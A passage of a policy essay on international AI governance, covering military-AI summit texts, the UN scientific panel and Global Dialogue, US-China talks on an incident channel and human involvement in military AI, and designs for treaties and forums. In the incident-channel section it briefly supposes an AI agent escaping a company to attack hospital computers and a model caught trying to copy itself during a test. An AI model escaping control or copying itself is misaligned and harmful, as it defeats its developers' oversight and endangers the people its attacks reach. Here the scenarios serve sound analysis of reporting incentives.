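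Hard wording can also put off states that are not great powers. The United States launched its Political Declaration at The Hague with a clause on AI in nuclear command and control, and few governments joined. Palayer and Bruun report that some saw the clause as legitimising nuclear weapons. The United States removed it, and the declaration had 45 members by November 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, and 58 by the end of 2024. The drafters in Seoul seem to have learned from this, because their nuclear sentence ends by reaffirming the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The sentence lost them little support overall, since about as many states endorsed the Seoul text as the one from The Hague.

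### Did it drive the United States away?

The large fall in signatories came in A Coruña, after the sentence on nuclear weapons had been removed. Yasmin Afina, a researcher, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. This may well be true of some of the forty or so that attended and didn't sign, but it doesn't explain the American refusal well. The United States had recently been giving other countries much the same advice as the A Coruña text contains. In 2024, the members of the Political Declaration set up working groups in Washington to promote rigorous testing, training for military personnel, auditable documentation and legal reviews of AI systems.

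The change of administration is a better explanation. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also mentions that the summit lost momentum because it took place months later than planned, and that the United States and Europe were quarrelling over Greenland. None of these reasons relates to how the text describes an audit trail.

RSIS also thinks the nuclear sentence is missing because states with nuclear weapons don't want conditions on how they use them. An expert commission that grew out of the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear risk, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Yet the United States had endorsed the Seoul sentence a year earlier, so it was apparently willing to make a voluntary statement in 2024, but that is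 little evidence of whether it would have accepted a treaty. If the Spanish hosts left the subject out to keep the support of Washington and Beijing, they didn't succeed with either.

### Two resolutions that everyone could support

Membership is broadest at the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat in the General Assembly. In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI there. The American one, in March, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China's, in July, was about helping poorer countries build the ability to develop and use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution.

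The resolutions were easy to support, partly because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that do not bind governments. Natorski quotes a passage from the American text that sets the technology's "new opportunities" beside its "potential risks and challenges". A government would have little reason to dispute that wording and could hardly violate it.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the Assembly that year. Their resolution kept much of the spirit of the Seoul text, but Palayer and Bruun point out that it did not mention weapons of mass destruction. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained. This version, without the nuclear sentence, had more than twice as many supporters as the Seoul text, although voting for a resolution isn't the same as endorsing a summit text.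 The resolution's main practical request was that the secretary-general collect governments' views and publish them in a report.

### A scientific panel and a dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments, companies and others. The Dialogue has no power to set rules. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close "digital divides", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026).

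Although Trump was already president, the United States did not block this consensus on AI, which the European Union welcomed. The United States was willing to object to other texts at the same meeting. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

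Six months later, in February 2026, the United States did object, demanding a vote when the Assembly had only to appoint the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

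The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything. Its terms of reference had not changed since the Assembly adopted them in August, so their wording cannot have driven the United States away. Her complaint about the panel "as currently constituted" might refer to its members or its structure, but most of her speech was about the UN's proper role.

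Under a consensus rule, this objection would have stopped the appointments, but the Assembly can decide by majority, so the panel went ahead. The majority could not make the United States take notice of the panel, however, and a forum on frontier AI loses a lot if the United States ignores it. The panel's first report estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so an agreement among all the other UN members would cover only about a tenth.

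### What Geneva produced

The Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 member states, far more than at any AI summit, though Brookings described it as the first international AI forum with all 193 at the table. A senior adviser from the White House science office attended for the United States and spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

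The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard, and governments did not negotiate a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two are AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. In a private discussion that Brookings held afterwards, several participants thought the talks were the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found them abstract.

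The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions and are probably more informative than the summary. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others, including companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first. This supports the earlier suggestion that a large membership weakens safety texts mainly by shifting their focus to other topics.

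China is comfortable with that agenda. It usually speaks at the UN alongside the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, and after the February vote it asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". But the coalition's members have their own reasons for wanting this, and would presumably want it without China's urging.

The panel's report dealt with risk more directly than the governments did. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also argued that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. That probably helps to keep the membership broad, but it leaves governments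 to decide on policy. They have one more session in which to try, in New York in May 2027, before the Dialogue's current mandate ends.

### The military gap

The panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI. Their remit includes a criminal using a chatbot to attack a power grid, but not a military unit using the same model for the same attack. It also excludes autonomous weapons, targeting software, nuclear command, and accidents with systems that an army has built for itself.

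This restriction makes it easier for rivals to join, because they don't have to discuss their weapons. It also excludes from discussion some of the dangers that most worry them about each other. And it is awkward to apply to general-purpose models, because armed forces buy them from the same companies that supply civilians. In June 2026 Trump ordered national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

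Other UN talks do cover autonomous weapons, under a treaty on inhumane weapons, but they work by consensus and have moved slowly. In 2024, after more than a decade, the governments involved still couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Palayer and Bruun describe resistance from a different government on almost every point. Russia wanted a definition before any discussion of rules, and was one of the few to resist a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or control. The United States resisted the idea that the laws of war also forbid weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, again called for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the Geneva session, but that meeting had no mandate to negotiate them.

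### Which power left, and why it matters

China was the first to stop endorsing the military texts, in 2024, when the wording became firmer. A vaguer text might have kept its support. The United States stopped later, and softer wording would probably not have prevented that, because it turned down measures it had promoted itself and voted against a panel that can only publish reports. At the UN, it objected to an international body taking up the subject at all.

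China's support for the UN has not faced a comparable test, because no UN text on AI has asked China to give anything up. A resolution calling for limits on the release of open-weight models would be such a test, but nobody has introduced one. China has also been preparing an alternative to the UN. In July 2026, within two weeks of the Geneva session, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

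## What have the United States and China agreed on their own?

The United States and China have also discussed AI without other governments. Every summit so far has combined a large number of countries with the rivalry between these two, so their bilateral talks help show which one makes texts vague. Their joint statements should be more precise than the summit texts if large numbers are the cause, and about as vague if rivalry is.

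### One meeting and one sentence under Biden

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, both governments called the talks constructive and mainly described general views on AI's risks, safety and governance. Each also reported making one complaint, the Americans about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government promised to do anything about a dangerous model, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

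Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Giving a computer the authority to launch, for example, would clearly break this promise, though outsiders would be unlikely to see it happen.

The two presidents' promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons probably changed little, because both countries would most likely have done so anyway. American policy since 2022 had been to keep a person involved in every step critical to that decision, and Chinese leaders seem very unlikely to let software order a launch. But China had not made this promise publicly before, and its officials can now cite it if a general ever proposes giving software that control.

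Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which had a broader sentence about nuclear weapons. China may have accepted the statement with the United States because its wording was narrower or because the forum was smaller.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May begins with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity", to which Chinese officials add "respect". Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Specialists consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, were more cautious about what the newly announced dialogue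 channels would achieve.

The visit doesn't seem to have committed either government to anything specific on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), news of a planned AI dialogue first appeared on 21 July. The talks would be the first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month.

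The talks began in New York on 20 September, led by economic officials. Vice-premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in its headline but covered it in only one sentence, after three paragraphs on trade. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* added that the officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

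Diplomats and national security officials had held the talks in Geneva. The change of negotiators could matter because Underdal's law assumes that negotiators don't link an issue to other deals. If the same people negotiate tariffs, soybeans and AI, one government could offer a concession on tariffs in exchange for one on AI. There is no public sign that either government has tried this.

### Two versions of the September agreement

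Xi came to Washington a few days later. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day don't fit this very well, since the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) describes him urging safeguards while Trump resists curbs. Perhaps Trump meant only that neither government wanted binding limits, which could well be true.

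Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* on 25 September that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its list of results late that night in another *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's government published its own version the next day.

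ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly the same. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also gives November. Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel within about a day, in wording they had evidently agreed on.

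They differed over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new name. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout its passage on the dialogue. The name matters little, although "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" might sound rarer than it is. The discrepancy suggests some caution about agreements that only American officials have reported.

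### Who answers, and when does it ring?

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz reported that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

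The September texts create a channel but do not require either government to use it. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was clearer about when a government had to call. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could risk starting a nuclear war.

The channel might still work for some incidents because governments would have their own reasons to call. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in Hangzhou and starts attacking hospital computers in Ohio. The Chinese government would want Washington to know this was an accident, since the Americans might otherwise treat it as an attack and retaliate. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which fits this case well.

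Suppose an American laboratory catches a new model trying to copy itself during a test, and no copy gets out of the lab. Reporting this to Beijing would reveal how advanced the model is and embarrass the company. The information could be very useful to Chinese developers, who might be about to train something similar, but the American government would gain little by sharing it. Without a rule about which near misses to report, the two governments will probably use the channel mainly to report accidents that the other was about to notice anyway.

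A call about an accident helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which described China's one-page statement as "light on details". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, still saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders.

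### Did the November dialogue happen?

Chinese officials were willing to talk but gave no timetable. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to continue the dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

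It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Their discussion could be counted, generously, as the promised exchange, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of what Bessent said on his return mentions a separate session of officials.

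### What Bessent expected to share

Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, which Reuters covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

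Of the topics in the two governments' talks, this one is the most directly relevant to catastrophic misuse. Chinese developers can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so testing before release is their last chance to find a dangerous capability. If American methods helped them find one, people in both countries would be safer, whether or not those developers had signed anything.

However, "best practices" could mean very little. The international network of safety institutes, which includes the American one, published its guidance on testing in July, and emailing Beijing a copy could count as an exchange. At the other extreme, the two governments could share their actual tests for biological weapons, but sharing those with a rival would be unwise. Between these extremes, they might usefully share methods for getting a model to perform at its best and for spotting faults in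 a test environment. Sharing these methods also carries some risk, as Singer warned British officials in 2024.

Bessent was also describing what he expected, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention testing. The plan is best treated as an American proposal until Chinese officials confirm it.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more than those from September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was a change of tone from September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

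The next day, Bessent told CNBC about another agreement, which he called very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

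These are different rules. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the last version would allow it because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first would not because the drones are making military decisions without a human. The first would also rule out some missile defences that fire automatically because people are too slow to react, and neither government is likely to want to give those up. If there is an agreement, it is probably closer to the last version.

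Even that version overlaps with what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima, since launching nuclear weapons is surely a major military operation, but it would go further by also covering conventional attacks. Requiring that a human be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control. An officer who presses a button on the recommendation of software is involved, even if the officer understands little about the recommendation.

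The Chinese account contains neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His appeal is compatible with what Bessent described, but it isn't an agreement and isn't specifically about armed forces. The report does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

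China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because Chinese officials may have accepted the principle in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or left it for the action plan. But China made the September channel public almost at once, so it was willing to confirm AI agreements it regarded as settled. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

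### New chip rules in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

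That same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning about a deal on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Xi still met Trump that week and asked for more coordination on AI, which suggests that chip controls don't make cooperation impossible. But the controls may have done some harm, since China confirmed so little afterwards. Neither inference is conclusive, because the leaders also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, and nobody knows what China would have confirmed if the commerce department had waited.

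Bessent argued the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That claim is easier to believe about a rule on launching attacks than about anything that affects how companies build models. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A limit on frontier models would directly affect that lead.

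### How deep are these agreements?

The questions that distinguished the summit texts also apply to agreements between the United States and China: what must a government do, by when, and what would break the promise?

| Item | Whose account | What a government has to do | Deadline | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Both | Nothing further | None | Nothing |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Both | Keep humans in control of the decision | None | Letting AI decide to launch |
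| Beijing meeting, May 2026 | Both, in general terms | Apparently nothing specific on AI | None | Nothing |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Both | Meet again | November 2026 | Failing to meet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Set up a channel | None | Never setting it up |
| Sharing test methods, November 2026 | American | Unclear, since Bessent only "expected" it | None | Nothing yet |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | American | Keep a human involved in major operations | None | Launching one without a human |
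| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | American | Not defined | None | Nothing |

The nuclear statement is the most precise item in the table, but the incident channel may turn out to be the deepest. Each government would probably have kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons without the statement, but they would be much less likely to warn each other about AI accidents without the channel. The channel will have no depth if it has no staff and nobody uses it.

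Nearly everything the United States and China have discussed concerns their own conduct, whereas at Bletchley governments left most of the work to companies. That makes a breach easier to attribute, but nothing in the table obliges an American or Chinese developer to test a model, delay its release or protect its weights. The Seoul ministers' statement, though hedged, went further on frontier models because governments at least planned to propose thresholds.

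### The rivalry without the crowd

One hopeful reading of this record is that rivals can agree if they choose a narrow enough subject. China rejected a broad text on military AI and then accepted one sentence about nuclear launches. In September, the two governments confirmed an incident channel in almost identical words, and they didn't have to satisfy ninety countries that cared more about development. On this reading, large forums do damage by widening the agenda, and two powers can avoid this by discussing one danger at a time.

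The less hopeful reading is that the narrow subjects were the easy ones. When Trump and Xi turned to AI in general, they came up with "minimum guardrails" and did not discuss what that meant. A critic could blame the New Delhi Declaration's vagueness on its ninety signatories, but in Shenzhen only two leaders had to agree.

Both readings have some merit, but rivalry doesn't make every agreement vague. According to the White House, China promised in September to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two governments were also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. The comparison is a little unfair because coal is easier to define than a dangerous AI model, but officials could still have named one kind of AI incident that requires a phone call.

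The American government has been more open about its reluctance. Trump has said publicly that he won't allow strong regulation, and a bilateral agreement needs both countries' consent. It is harder to judge how much regulation China would accept. Xi's appeals to keep AI under human control don't restrict any model or company, and he risks little by making them while the American president is certain to refuse anything stricter. If Trump proposed a limit on open-weight releases, Xi might be the less willing of the two.

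Rivalry may still be part of the reason for Trump's reluctance. Reuters reported that he didn't want new guardrails in September because he hoped to preserve American leadership. A government with that worry should be more willing to accept a limit that also binds its rival, and talks between the two countries are the obvious place to negotiate one. So far, neither president appears to have proposed such a limit.

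Trump and Xi will probably have another chance in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 5 December RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump's statement that Xi would attend. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, described how the Americans had already pared down the summit's agenda, leaving it as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Tariffs and the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time. On AI, even a one-sentence Chinese confirmation of the military understanding would be progress, since only the Americans have described it so far.

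## Can a forum be designed for both breadth and depth?

Even if China confirmed the military understanding, it would cover only two armies. The summits include far more governments but have drifted towards subjects that nearly everyone likes, and the groups without China have reluctant members of their own. Diplomats in other fields have tried several ways around this problem. They have negotiated in a small group inside a large meeting, admitted members in stages, limited the talks to one narrow subject, or written conditions for when a treaty takes effect. (Any of these can be combined with commitments that are stricter for some members than for others, as Gilligan recommended.)

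### A small room inside a large one

In a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best of the day. Track 2 would be a wider meeting about AI's benefits for the public, and the host would choose its agenda. Any political declarations would concentrate on Track 1.

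The memo suggests four criteria for a seat in Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over developers of state-of-the-art models, its concentration of experts, and its AI regulation, finished or in progress. On this basis it lists the European Union and 15 states: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would attend too, perhaps as observers.

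The memo's main criterion for the small group is capability, so China would be included. At Bletchley, the British hosts chose the small group mainly by trust and limited it to like-minded states. Selecting by capability suits the risks for which China's signature matters most, but the members could not safely discuss anything they would want to hide from a rival.

The best argument for two tracks is that they protect the agenda. Wide membership seems to have weakened the later summit texts mostly by moving them to other topics, and Track 1's topic would stay fixed. A committee of its members would keep a multi-year roadmap, and the previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika". Such a committee could have kept the severe-risk thresholds promised in Seoul on the agenda in Paris. But the memo leaves each host with final authority over what its summit produces, so a host as uninterested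 as France could still have published a text without the thresholds.

Two tracks would help less with vetoes. If ceilings were scattered randomly, the lowest of 16 would average about 0.6 out of 10, compared with 0.1 for the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. That is a small improvement, and both the United States and China would be among the 16.

The proposal also loses some legitimacy because its list includes no African or Latin American country, although Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues expect people to complain about "a small club of rich countries", and reply that poorer countries already have a voice in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The membership criteria are also open to interpretation. If Track 1 admitted only countries with frontier developers, it might have three or four members,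 probably not including the Netherlands and Spain. Governments could spend a long time arguing about the list before they discussed any AI models.

The memo's list of contributors is some sign that people in China could accept the plan. The 30 contributors include researchers from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, alongside several from Google DeepMind and Western universities. However, none of them speaks for a government, and they did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

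### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group that starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others later can end up with a deeper agreement than one that admits everyone at the beginning. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founding members to 27.

The order matters because a veto protects the status quo. In the five-state example, the fifth state can hold a new agreement down to a 2 because there is no agreement without its consent. But if the other four have already adopted a 6, and any change requires consensus, the fifth state cannot lower the rule after it joins, because any of the four can block the change.

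Requiring unanimity also makes the agreement hard to deepen later. If the four founders want to move to an 8, the fifth state can block the change, much as the WTO's growing membership made new trade rules harder to agree. This is a serious drawback for frontier AI, since a safety rule written for this year's models may be out of date by the next summit. The founders would have to either finish deepening the agreement before admitting anyone or keep the power to tighten it without unanimity.

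A state that wants no more than a 2 also needs a reason to join an agreement set at 6. The founders can offer it easier terms, wait for its views to change, or put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* tested something close to the third option on 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015. Agreements with more provisions restricting trade tended to attract more members after they took effect, and their members amended them more often.

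This could be because companies in countries outside an agreement lose sales and so press their governments to join. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention, for example, restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fishing practices and joined. Companies inside an agreement may also come to profit from strict rules and ask for stricter ones. The study is only evidence of an association, and it counts amendments without measuring how much they changed behaviour.

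It is harder to say what an AI coalition could withhold from China. The United States already restricts advanced chips, the obvious candidate, to stay ahead. Those restrictions would give China a reason to sign a safety agreement only if Washington promised to relax them in return, and it has been tightening them instead.

Access to customers may be more promising. American companies already build Chinese open-weight models into their products, and members of a coalition could allow this only for models that have passed agreed safety tests. A Chinese developer would then have a commercial reason to want its government to join. The restriction would target the developer's income, so it could work even though criminals would ignore it.

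The main objection to admitting members in stages is that latecomers resent rules they did not write. The GovAI workshop predicted in 2023 that China would react this way, and the Chinese reaction to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies fits that prediction. China did accept other countries' rules when it joined the WTO, but the negotiations took 15 years, and membership offered China secure access to export markets, which a safety agreement would not.

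China also now has an alternative forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By November 2026 it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and building AI skills in the Global South. The agreement's aims also include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to a summary on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. If a coalition of democracies began without China and expected it to apply later, China could instead wait for the coalition's members to join its own organisation.

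Phasing in commitments instead of members would avoid some of this. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mostly committed them to research and cooperation. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on chemicals. States could join the convention without joining the protocol, and reluctant states had a part in writing the convention even if they disliked the limits. The AI summit series began similarly, with a broad statement of the danger at Bletchley, but governments have not yet added a protocol that sets limits on AI.

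### One danger at a time

A narrower subject can make rivals more willing to talk, as the sentence on nuclear weapons showed. Researchers have used quite different tests to try to work out which AI subjects would suit talks between the United States and China.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that rivals can research together with little risk of advancing dangerous capabilities, revealing sensitive information or giving one side an opening to do harm. Two areas did well on these criteria: shared protocols for safety work, and verification, or ways to check whether somebody has kept a promise about AI. Verification suits joint work because neither government would trust a checking tool that only the other had built.

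*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for existing agreement between the two countries. It compares more than 40 of their policy and corporate documents, read in the original languages, on which risks they describe and how they propose to govern them. It finds strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the value of involving many kinds of participants.

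Two governments could discuss a subject without an argument if their documents overlap on it. But the overlap may not last, since an American administration that disliked the word "inclusivity" in Paris would probably not start talks with inclusive participation. An agreement may also change little if both countries already agree on the subject, as with the easier music in the orchestra example. So the third test of a useful subject is whether anybody would behave differently after an agreement on it.

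The table applies all three tests to some possible subjects. The entries are rough judgements, and a well-informed diplomat might change several of them.

| Subject | Safe to discuss with a rival? | Do both governments seem willing? | Would it change much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Yes | Yes | Probably little |
| A list of AI incidents that require a call | Mostly | Perhaps | Yes, if both obey it |
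| Tools for checking compliance | Mostly | Unclear | Only once there is a promise to check |
| A delay before releasing open-weight models with strong hacking skills | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Shared tests for biological weapons | No | Unclear | Perhaps |

The delay is the most interesting of these because it would extend what Z.ai did voluntarily with GLM-5.3. If the two governments agreed on a 60-day delay, neither would have to reveal how its models work or admit inspectors, and anyone could check compliance by comparing the announcement and release dates. A developer could cheat by finishing a model and announcing it late, but that would still delay the release. However, neither government has shown any wish for such a limit.

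Wide membership would help with this subject. Nearly every country has hospitals, banks and power companies with software to repair, so states without frontier developers could join to receive early warnings and access for their defenders. Only the few states with developers would have to wait. Ninety members would not have to weaken the rule to accommodate one another, because most of them would benefit from it and give up almost nothing.

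Narrow agreements have drawbacks. This one would do nothing about loss of control inside a laboratory or the pace of development. Negotiators who discuss a single danger also have less to trade. Britain gave way on power plant pollution in the 1980s partly because other governments could compensate its allies, and negotiators who may discuss only release dates cannot offer such compensation. A small success might also give politicians an excuse to stop there.

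### When should the promises start to bind?

A treaty usually takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. Negotiators can decide what counts as enough, and therefore which states have a veto.

The simplest rule for when a treaty takes effect is to count the states that have ratified it. The High Seas Treaty, on protecting ocean life, needed 60 ratifications. It reached that number on 19 September 2025 and became binding 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. No single country could prevent this, but an AI treaty with the same rule could take effect without any country that has a frontier developer.

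The Montreal Protocol of 1987 could take effect once only 11 states had ratified it, provided that they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1989. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The treaty is still not in force, 30 years after it opened for signature.

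We can apply these rules to AI using the UN scientific panel's estimate of shares in the largest AI supercomputers: about 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else.

| Rule for an AI treaty | Who could prevent it from taking effect |
|---|---|
| Any 60 states | No single country |
| 11 states with two-thirds of computing power | The United States |
| 11 states with 90 per cent of computing power | The United States or China |
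| All 15 states on the Track 1 list | Any of the 15 |

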